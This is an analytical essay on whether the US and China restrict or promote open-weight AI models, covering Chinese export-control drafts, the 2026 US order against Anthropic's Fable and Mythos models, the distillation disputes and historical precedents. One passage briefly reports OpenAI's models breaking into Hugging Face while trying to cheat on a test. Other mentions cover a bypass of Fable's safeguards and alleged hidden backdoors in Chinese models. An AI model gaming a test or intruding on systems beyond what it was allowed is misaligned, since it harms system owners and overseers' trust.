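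Chinese lawyers and officials were discussing limits on open models well before Xi's speech. At a roundtable in May 2026, legal experts proposed three tiers of control. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file paperwork, and more advanced technology would need a security review. Companies could not publish the most sensitive frontier models, or could offer them only within China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, which Reuters described in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026).

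For the top tier, a ban on publication would keep a dangerous model's weights away from criminals everywhere. The other option, keeping the weights within China, would mainly deny them to foreigners, and it would be hard to enforce if thousands of Chinese companies could download them. Neither option was government policy, but their appearance in an official journal suggests that Beijing found the subject acceptable to discuss.

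Potkin reported on July 7 that China's Ministry of Commerce had met over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Three people familiar with the talks confirmed this, and two of them said the discussion covered open models as well as closed ones. Officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offenses and restricting who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups. They had not settled the scope of any limits, which might apply only to future models. According to Kotasthane and colleagues, the Financial Times reported two weeks later that regulators were asking companies whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese weights freely.

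One reason for the talks was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April. Mythos can find and exploit software flaws on its own, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, mostly so they could fix their systems. Two of Potkin's sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use it against China. Beijing was thus considering limits on its own models while still behind, partly because an American model had shown what such systems could do. This counts against the idea that a country turns to restrictions only once it leads.

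Ten days after Potkin's story, Xi praised openness in Shanghai, and Moonshot published K3's weights later that month. But the ministry kept working, and on October 16 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code. It would restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities (Xie and Huang, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xinhua, 2026).

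For models that contain restricted technology, the draft's effect depends on how they reach foreign users.

| Way of reaching foreign users | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an app, a website or a programming interface | No export license needed |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | License, which can be automatic |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary export license |
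| Publication as open source | License, nearly automatic |
| Technology that is already public | No export license needed |

As a result, a company might find it easier to publish a restricted model for the whole world than to install a private copy for one foreign customer. The ministry's spokesperson defended the easier terms in Xi's words, saying that China encourages "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Members of the new Shanghai organization would get further help with some exports.

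The draft could still become the basis for a release limit. If companies need a license to publish, the government can examine a model before its weights are released, and officials who now approve applications almost immediately could take longer. The ban on exporting malicious-code technology might matter even more. Any model that is very good at programming can probably write malware, so the government would have to decide whether publishing its weights counts as exporting the banned technology.

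The effects have been mild so far. Companies have had to register certain technology transfers since the day of the announcement. On October 22, an account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration for publishing models and licensing them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). It also said that AI companies could continue their business "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 that same month (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026), and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November. The public had until November 15 to comment on the draft, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

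Both China's technological position and the danger of misuse could explain the proposal. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) connected it to China's shift from importing technology to also exporting it. A country with more technology worth copying has more to protect, which is consistent with the position explanation. However, the ministry gave misuse as its first reason, and the items on malware and software flaws fit that reason well.

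### Restriction once openness has done its job

Kotasthane and colleagues expect Beijing to restrict its best models when it no longer gains much from giving them away. They set out three thresholds that China would have to cross, roughly in order:

- The Chinese industry shrinks from hundreds of developers to between five and eight large ones, which the government can coordinate. This is already under way.
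- Foreign companies become so dependent on Chinese cloud services that switching would be costly. In August 2026 they thought this would take another 12 to 18 months.
- Open models from other countries keep prices low by themselves, so that further Chinese releases do little extra harm to American companies. They consider the timing of this one the most uncertain.

They predict that restrictions will begin around late 2028 and tighten gradually. Companies might sell access to a new model for six months before publishing it, or need a license to provide the largest ones abroad. They might also publish a model without the parts that let it use tools or understand images. Friendly countries could get better terms.

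The first threshold probably matters less than they think. China may have hundreds of developers, but only a handful make models near the frontier, and the Ministry of Commerce has already held talks with several of the big companies.

The third threshold also conflicts somewhat with the purpose of restricting. If other countries' open models are good enough to keep prices low without China, foreign customers can switch to them when China withholds its own, so China would lose little by restricting but also gain little. Kotasthane and colleagues recognize that China would have real leverage only if its rivals took a long time to fill the gap, perhaps 12 to 18 months. But then China's releases would still have been holding down American prices a good deal, and the third threshold might not have been met. Dependence on Chinese cloud services could get around this problem, because customers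 might stay even when good alternatives existed.

They also give a reason to doubt their own forecast. China came to dominate solar panels but never restricted their export, because it made its money by selling them abroad. It could likewise leave AI models unrestricted if they bring customers to Chinese cloud services. China has been less willing to share know-how, though. The October draft also covers some methods of making solar panels, and exporters of certain walking robots will need licenses from December 29, according to TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026).

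### Restriction because a model is too dangerous

In *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, says China might conclude, as the United States has, that models like Mythos are too dangerous to release, especially openly.

Webster considers four developments that might make Beijing restrict open models. The first is dissidents using them to organize against the Communist Party, which he thinks is unlikely to prompt restrictions. Anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience has to get through identity checks and surveillance, and running the most capable models can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He takes cyberattacks on Chinese interests more seriously. If a Chinese model contributed to a disaster abroad, China could be blamed as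 it was over Covid, and its reputation could suffer. But China was already vulnerable to hacking, and attackers need skill and computing power as well as a good model, so he doesn't expect a model reaching a particular test score to change Beijing's mind.

A demonstration that AI could help make a biological or chemical weapon might alarm Chinese leaders more. Even then, they could continue to allow open releases but require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests. Webster's last possibility is that something goes badly wrong with an American model first. Because China is a few months behind, its officials could see the danger in advance and hold back the next Chinese release.

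Webster assumes that officials weigh these risks against the economic and political benefits, and that companies will want to keep publishing unless the government stops them. He is wary of continually asking when China will ban open models, which he says may repeat the mistake of American scholars who spent decades asking when it would become a democracy.

ChinaTalk published three scenarios for what would happen when a Chinese laboratory built its own Mythos, using an invented model called GLM 6. In "let it rip," Z.ai publishes the weights within hours. Beijing learns what the model can do at about the same time as everyone else, then tightens the rules for later models. The second scenario borrows from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for sharing Mythos with selected organizations. Ministries and important companies get the Chinese model first. The public gets a weakened version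 months later, after officials have put off the decision because nobody wants the blame. In the "black box" scenario, the security services keep the full model for themselves and use it for hacking.

The writers disagreed about the odds. Schneider gave the Glasswing story 65% and open release 20%, reasoning that the benefits of openness are spread thinly across the Chinese government, while the harm would fall on a powerful security establishment that doesn't want to share its hacking tools. Zakaria gave the Glasswing story and open release 45% each, and Ottinger gave them 45% and 35%. Zhang thought the black box most likely, at 45%, and pointed to China's history of secret strategic projects, such as its nuclear weapons program.

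Whether China would restrict a model depends partly on whether officials would know what it could do before its release. Zakaria didn't think Chinese regulators tested models for hacking or biological abilities, so a laboratory would have to warn them. Zhang suspected that regulators were in close enough contact with the laboratories to find out. The release of GLM-5.3 is some evidence that China would "let it rip," but the model was still several months behind the best American models at hacking, so one that clearly matched Mythos would be a better test.

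### Openness as a lasting policy

Matt Sheehan, who researches Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks open source has too many political advantages for the Communist Party to give it up, according to The Strategist. His view explains Beijing's behavior up to December 2026 well, but it assumes that the advantages will continue to outweigh the risks, and nobody knows whether they would after a serious attack using a Chinese model.

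The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, expects open and closed models to exist side by side. It stresses how vague Xi's slogan is and what the chair said about companies' choices. It doubts that China would share a frontier model of unprecedented power, and says that keeping such a model closed could make sense if China overtook the United States. Coexistence is probably the safest forecast, partly because it would be hard to prove wrong. China already has both kinds of model, and almost any future short of a complete ban would fit.

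| Forecast | Expected outcome | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Kotasthane and colleagues | Gradual restrictions from about late 2028 | Beijing acts when openness stops bringing strategic gains |
| Webster | Restrictions only if new risks outweigh the benefits | Officials weigh security against development, and companies still want to publish |
| Sheehan | Openness continues | Its political advantages remain larger than its risks |
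| The Strategist | Open and closed models continue together | Beijing keeps its options open and lets companies choose |
| ChinaTalk | Open release, limited access or secrecy | A Chinese model matches Mythos, and the result depends on what officials know beforehand |

None of these forecasts depends on China's rank alone, but the gap with the United States could affect several of them. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Zakaria asked what Beijing would do if American models were already two or three generations beyond Mythos. Ottinger thought an open release would become more likely, because China would no longer be the one "opening the floodgates." Zhang agreed, provided the American lead was bringing real economic or military gains.

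If China took the lead in AI, it would lose the early warning that Webster describes, because its own laboratories would be the first to encounter new dangers. Its releases would also make new abilities publicly available for the first time. Because of these risks, it might stop publishing its best models even if it cared nothing about the revenue. Outside observers would find it hard to tell whether safety was the reason or whether China had supported openness only while it was behind.

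## Why the United States supports open weights while it leads

The American government has encouraged open weights since July 2025, although American companies have led the overall race throughout. A country that favored openness only while it was behind wouldn't do this. Supporters of the position explanation can reply that the United States trails China in open-weight models, so Washington may want openness only in that part of the race. The timing partly supports this reply, because American officials began promoting open weights only after DeepSeek, but they had already chosen not to restrict them when the best open models were still American.

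### From permission to promotion

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of models whose weights are widely available. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024. The study found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them later, and recommended that the government keep watching for new risks. The report was positive about open models, but NTIA had limited power to set policy, as Interconnects later noted.

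Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the United States was then ahead in open models as well as closed ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule.

DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. Many people called it a "Sputnik moment" for American AI, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and national security. That July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI (archived in AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan says open models could let start-ups avoid depending on one supplier, businesses and agencies keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics run experiments that require access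 to the weights. It also says that open models could become global standards in some areas, which gives them "geostrategic value," and that America therefore needs leading ones "founded on American values."

The measures that followed were modest. The government was to make it easier to buy computing power for short periods, give researchers more access to private companies' machines and models, and help small businesses adopt open models. The plan let developers choose between open and closed release, and it offered leading laboratories no money to publish their best work. The support was still surprising because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from American openness, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025).

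The US government thus went from permitting open weights to promoting them at about the time the country lost its lead in them. But the new administration also disliked regulation in general, and the first policy heading in its plan is about removing red tape. Because R1 was released on the day the new president took office, we can't tell from the timing whether the lost lead or the dislike of regulation mattered more.

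### The order against Fable and Mythos

The harshest American restriction on AI models in 2026 applied to two closed models from an American company. On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a license to give any foreigner, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

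The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had found only minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

The order also applied export law more broadly than Commerce had before. Commerce had told companies in three earlier opinions that using software remotely didn't count as exporting it, and it had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the order's worldwide reach unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

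The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On June 26 Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then.

Because these models ran on machines Anthropic controlled, Washington could cut off access, wait for changes and then restore it. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter would have had almost no effect.

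The order also gave foreign customers a reason to want open weights, and Z.ai took advantage of it the next day.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and within days officials were again discussing how to restrict Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would have cut off American access unless the government granted a license. It had also drafted rules that treated Chinese models as a supply-chain risk. The White House had considered letting American companies host the models only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation blocked all of these efforts, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Some of those officials had left by July 2026.

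This time the discussion reached the president's chief of staff and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce. The options included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to New York Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Just Security reported that they also included a national emergency declaration and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators.

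In public, the administration tried to distinguish openness from theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, said that ordinary distillation was vital to open innovation but that covert, industrial-scale distillation was unacceptable. He accused Moonshot of copying Fable in this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for companies that did so. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) pointed out that this distinction could let Washington act against Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general.

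After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration dropped the idea of a ban for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. According to the Times, OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition." Anthropic denies ever asking for a ban on open weights. Most of the evidence about private lobbying comes from unnamed people, some of whom probably took a side in the dispute.

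### What the industry letter asks for

Twenty-five companies and organizations published Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on July 24, during this debate. The letter argues that America will lead in AI by getting the technology into factories, hospitals, farms and small businesses, regardless of who has the best model. It says open weights help because they are cheap to build on, create competition at several levels of the industry, and keep customers from getting locked into one supplier.

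The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," including modified copies that are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared data sets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models." It also asks lawmakers to address unlawful copying through narrow rules that do not restrict ordinary distillation. The text does not mention China, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out, although Chinese models had caused the dispute.

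A company could sign the letter without promising to publish anything. The letter recommends using efficient, specialized models for most work and "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems." A company could follow that advice while keeping its best models closed and selling access to them, so we can infer little from the signatures about what each company would do with a frontier model of its own.

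### Who signed

By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The theory of complements predicts that companies will support open models if they sell something people buy along with AI, or if they use AI in their own products. The table sorts some signatories by what they mainly sell.

| Main business | Signed at launch | Joined by August 3 |
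|---|---|---|
| Chips and other hardware | Nvidia, Dell | AMD, Intel, Cisco |
| Cloud computing and hosting | Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face | Amazon, CoreWeave, Cloudflare |
| Apps and online services | Meta, Palantir, Box, ServiceNow, Replit | Google, Uber, Spotify, Zoom |
| Models, some or all of them open | Mistral, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Reflection | Cohere, Liquid AI |
| Mostly closed models | None | OpenAI |
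| Investment, advocacy or nonprofit work | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Linux Foundation | ARK Invest, EleutherAI |

The launch list fits the theory, since none of the 25 signatories depended mainly on selling access to closed models. This is weak evidence, though, because nearly every technology company sells something that would benefit from cheaper AI. There is also no list of companies that refused to sign. The theory predicts that Oracle, a large cloud company, would sign. It isn't among the signatories, but it may not have bothered.

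Companies with leading models are a harder test of the theory. Google sells mostly closed models, but it can gain from open ones through its cloud and advertising businesses. SpaceX signed too, and it has plenty of revenue outside AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both live mainly by selling access to closed models, yet only OpenAI signed, which the theory can't explain. OpenAI had already published gpt-oss, and it joined over the weekend, when many other companies had signed and staying out had become more conspicuous. Amazon and Google have also each invested billions in Anthropic, so both had some interest in the success of a company that kept its models closed.

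A company's business still seems to predict its view of open weights better than its rank does. Nvidia, which leads the market for AI chips by a wide margin, wrote the most prominent defense of open weights, since each new model brings it customers. Elastic and Redis also signed it. Both once dropped open licenses for their own software, but they can use free models in their products.

### Anthropic's reasons for staying out

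Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a statement on Anthropic's website explaining the decision, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous abilities were "a public good."

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America's and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes its models, and the most dangerous model might be a secret one that only the army and the security services could use. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that don't do what their developers intend. For these risks, he thinks open-weight models may be more dangerous than closed ones, because developers can't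 monitor or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because the terrorists and criminals who might misuse them are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

He proposed instead that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part.

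Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control, but he disagreed that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, but defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests to settle questions like this.

Each of these measures would also benefit Anthropic commercially. The first two would slow its Chinese competitors, and mandatory tests could delay or stop a free rival. Under Habibi's theory, a company with a large lead would favor roughly this kind of regulation. But the tests would apply to Anthropic as well, and Amodei's concern about biology doesn't depend on who is leading.

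Anthropic opposes a ban on open weights as a category but supports conditions that could stop particular releases. In June, while objecting to the order against Fable, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair legal process. If open models had to pass mandatory tests, a regulator with that power could prevent the release of a dangerous model's weights.

### Government testing leaves open models out

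On August 4 the White House showed leading companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. It covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, which developers can submit voluntarily. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework exempts open models. According to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), the framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release.

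Exempting American open models from the White House's AI review is backwards from a safety standpoint, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. The exemption makes more sense if officials thought these models were too far behind the closed frontier to be very dangerous. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, said that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. If so, the exemption depends partly on open models staying behind.

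A voluntary program couldn't have done much about Kimi K3, because Moonshot has no need to please Washington. But critics thought lighter treatment of open models would help Chinese developers, who make most of the best ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

Officials were enthusiastic about open weights but did not treat them as a strategic technology. Later that month, the White House named 15 technologies as critical to national security. The list included cryptocurrency technology but not open-weight AI, according to Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

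### Action against distillation and Chinese models

American complaints about distillation had been growing all year. In February Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April Kratsios sent government agencies a memo about such campaigns. He wrote that "there is nothing open about supposedly open models" built by malicious copying, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

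On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six named Chinese companies of distilling American AI models. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, their advisory described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and said Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, in training K2 and K3. The agencies thought Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it. China's Commerce Ministry had already rejected the charge against Moonshot in July and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

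The dates suggest that Fable 5 can't have been the main source of K3's abilities. Fable 5 was available to the public for three days in June and again from July 1, and K3 launched on July 16. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training K3, but it must have done most of the work before then. It could have started copying from older American models much earlier.

By the autumn, Washington had done little to punish any of this. The advisory called for companies and governments to share information. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), as of mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, and it relied more on technical defenses, limits on government purchases and support for American open models.

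In November, officials were considering making American companies disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage their use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing (published in The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Two House committee chairmen were also investigating American companies that used Chinese AI, including Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Airbnb said it used only a limited number of Chinese models and ran them through American providers that kept its data separate.

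These measures concern who copies American models and who uses Chinese ones, and none would stop an American company from publishing its weights.

### What Congress might do to open weights

In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would have the government list foreign organizations that extract American models' abilities and would authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Such sanctions could block Moonshot's hosting contracts in the United States.

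By early December, members of Congress had also put forward three broader proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act the strongest such proposals so far, but none of the three had become law.

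Of the three, the MONITOR Act would probably affect open weights most, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If that requirement covers posting weights online, it would be a release limit for American companies. Under the other two, the effect would depend largely on whether the regulator had to finish its evaluation before release.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Depending on how courts applied it, this could discourage open releases without forbidding them, because a developer might have to pay for the behavior of copies it can't see. Congress could avoid this by exempting open models, as the White House did in August, but it would then lose its chance to stop the kind of release that is hardest to reverse.

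American law would also have trouble reaching foreign developers. A regulator could bar cloud companies in the United States from hosting an unapproved Chinese model, but Moonshot could still publish it from Beijing, and anyone outside the United States could download it. Strict domestic rules might therefore leave Chinese models with less American competition, which is one of the main objections to such rules.

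### Is it only the race America is losing?

A letter from Senator Tom Cotton (2026), chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, is the best evidence that Washington wants openness only where it trails. On July 29 he told the commerce secretary that America led in the most advanced closed models, while Chinese open-weight models had become dominant. He recommended strict limits on chip exports, a ban on government contractors' use of Chinese AI, and support for an American open ecosystem to rival China's. He saw no conflict between keeping America's lead in closed models and catching up in open ones. The AI Action Plan has much the same aims.

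But this reading doesn't explain why NTIA decided not to restrict open weights in 2024, when American companies led in both. It also doesn't easily explain why officials haven't banned Chinese models. If the main goal were to win the open-weight race, a ban would help by giving Amazon, Meta and others more customers at home. Officials repeatedly considered a ban and decided against it, largely because they disliked regulation and because American businesses wanted the Chinese models.

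Officials probably say America *needs* open models because it trails in open weights, but business interests and opposition to regulation better explain why they *allow* them. If an American company took back the lead, the government would have less reason to promote open models. Cloud and chip companies would still want them to be legal, and officials who opposed regulation would presumably still oppose it. But those officials might leave office, and the arguments over Kimi K3 suggest that a few staff changes can matter a great deal.

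### Does openness give away the lead?

American opponents of open release argue that it hands the country's lead to its rivals. If an American company released the weights of the best model, Chinese laboratories and the Chinese military could use and adapt it, and no one could cut off their access.

How much a release helps a rival depends on what the rival already has. When Amazon published Ergo, China already had a stronger open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Chinese laboratories gained little beyond some insight into how Amazon had built Ergo. The case against publishing a model like Claude Fable 5.2 is much stronger, but neither the Action Plan nor the industry letter calls for that.

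Supporters of openness correctly reply that closed models leak anyway, as the distillation campaigns show, but copies made that way are worse than the original. Kratsios said in his memo that they don't reproduce a model's full abilities, and Amodei thinks distillation can bring China to within a few months of the frontier but no closer. Publishing the weights would remove that delay. It would also make distillation easier, because the copier could produce as many answers as it liked on its own machines.

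The industry letter argues instead that leadership depends on how widely a country uses AI. That may be right about economic growth, where thousands of firms with decent models could matter more than a single firm with an excellent one. It is less convincing about hacking or weapons, because a single group with the best model could do a lot of damage.

Open models can also help with defense. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyze records of the attack, commercial closed models refused for security reasons, so it used open models on its own machines. Closed developers could fix this by giving trusted defenders fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but a victim would need to have been approved before the attack. The example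 doesn't rebut Amodei's point about biology, that defenders with the same model as the attacker still wouldn't have a vaccine in time.

### Will the world build on Chinese models?

The main American argument for openness is that if the United States doesn't supply good open models, everyone else will build on China's. Cotton warned that customers were already choosing Chinese models as a "good enough" substitute, and cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on them. That figure is probably much too high, because it seems to come from an investor's remark about start-ups that already used open models, and most start-ups didn't use open models.

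Even so, it isn't obvious what America loses when a company uses a Chinese model. Airbnb's copies of Qwen run on American providers' machines, and Alibaba can't turn them off. Cotton argues that Chinese models may contain hidden backdoors, which audits can't reliably find, and that they write less secure code when the user appears to be American. These risks are good reasons for defense contractors to avoid Chinese models, but they matter less to a business that uses a model to sort hotel reviews. American open models would also be only one way to address them, along with better testing.

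A customer who has built a product on Qwen has some reason to choose the next Qwen model, which gives China influence over standards. That influence lasts only while China keeps publishing competitive models and customers find switching inconvenient.

American companies also make money from Chinese open models. American cloud providers rent out machines to run Kimi and Qwen, and those machines mostly use American-designed chips. It therefore matters little to Nvidia whether a popular open model is Chinese or American. This may be why the industry letter defended open weights without mentioning China. It also means that chip and cloud companies have different interests from officials who want the world to use American models.

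Cheaper closed models could win back some customers, but price isn't the only reason to choose an open model. The June order showed foreign governments and companies that Washington could take away a closed American model overnight. Washington couldn't take back an American open model, which would reassure them but worries American security officials.

For now the United States can follow both arguments to some extent, by publishing models a little better than China's open ones and keeping its best models closed. This gets harder as Chinese models approach the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second on a major index in October, so to beat it with an open model, an American company would have had to publish something close to the best model in the world.

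## What a decisive lead would change in each country

In early December 2026 the best closed model was about three months ahead of the best open-weight one, so customers who thought the closed model cost too much could use a free one that was nearly as good. A developer with a lead of a year or two could charge far more, and its government would have something worth keeping from rivals. China has never had such a lead in AI, and OpenAI had one only before Chinese laboratories were serious competitors. Forecasts therefore have to be based on incentives and on how states treated other technologies in which they led.

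### What makes a lead decisive

A lead counts as decisive if rivals take long enough to offer a substitute. How long is enough depends on how many customers the leader can serve in the meantime.

Suppose a developer can charge each customer an extra $5 a month for being ahead, but only until a rival catches up. If it published the model, it would gain $20 per customer elsewhere, for example from its cloud business. Keeping the model closed earns

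5 × *L* × *s*

dollars per potential customer, where *L* is the length of the lead in months and *s* is the share of customers the developer has enough chips to serve. A developer that can serve everyone does better to close once its lead is longer than four months. One that can serve only a quarter of them needs a lead of more than sixteen. (The extra charge would really shrink as rivals got closer, so both leads would have to be longer.)

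Distillation caps *L*. Rivals can start training on a model's answers the day it goes on sale, so if copying it takes six months, the lead lasts about six months, even if rivals would have needed two years on their own. A leader can slow them down by selling only to customers it trusts, but then it serves fewer people and *s* falls.

China is weakest on *s*. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A Chinese laboratory could get around this by letting foreign cloud companies host a closed model under contract, but its weights would then be stored on machines that Washington might be able to reach. The same technical lead would therefore be worth less to a Chinese company than to an American one.

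A country can also have a decisive lead when none of its companies does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were almost level in October 2026. Even if all three were two years ahead of China, each would still have to compete with the other two, and an American company in fifth place would still have the usual reasons that trailing companies have to publish their weights.

Kotasthane and colleagues say real leverage requires a lead of 12 to 18 months. By that standard, neither country had a decisive lead in December 2026. Security agencies might consider a shorter lead decisive, since a few months' head start in finding software flaws could be very useful to them.

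### What earlier leaders sold and what they kept

In the late eighteenth century, Britain led the world in textile machinery. Its mills could sell cloth to almost anyone, but Parliament banned exports of cotton and linen machinery in 1774, and skilled workers could not legally take their trade abroad until 1824. These restrictions did not keep the technology in Britain. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and rebuilt the machines there, largely from memory.

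Parliament began to license exports of some machines in 1825 and repealed the ban in 1843. British machine makers wanted foreign customers, while many mill owners wanted to keep the machines from foreign competitors. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, and Britain became the leading advocate of free trade. Britain guarded its machines most closely early in its lead and became more open while it was still ahead, which is the opposite of what the reversal claim predicts. Free trade was still in Britain's interest, because its factories could outsell those of almost every other country.

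American copyright fits the position explanation better. The first federal copyright law, in 1790, protected only citizens and residents, so American publishers could print Charles Dickens without paying him. In 1891 Congress extended protection to foreigners whose own countries protected Americans. American authors had also wanted the change, because they struggled to compete with British novels that publishers could print without paying royalties. Later, when the United States had films, music and software to sell, it pressed other countries for strong protection, and in 1994 it got a global agreement on intellectual property.

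The change took about a century. The 1891 law protected English-language books only if printers set the type in the United States, and Congress kept a version of that rule until 1986. The country didn't join the main international copyright treaty until 1989. People who make money from an old policy can delay its reversal for a long time, even when the country as a whole has changed its position.

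China has recently restricted exports of know-how in several industries it leads. In December 2023 it banned exports of technology for making certain rare-earth magnets, adding to older bans on rare-earth refining methods. On July 15, 2025 it restricted exports of methods for making battery cathodes, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025), but it kept selling the batteries. In a note on its translation of the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the research center CSET took the 2025 restriction as a sign that China was confident it led the world in these technologies.

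With rare earths, China has also restricted exports of the product itself. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, it began requiring licenses to export some rare earths and magnets. That October it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods containing Chinese rare earths, a rule that Geopolitechs (2025) compared to America's own controls on foreign-made products. In November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a truce. A country that normally sells a product may still withhold it if a rival has no other supplier.

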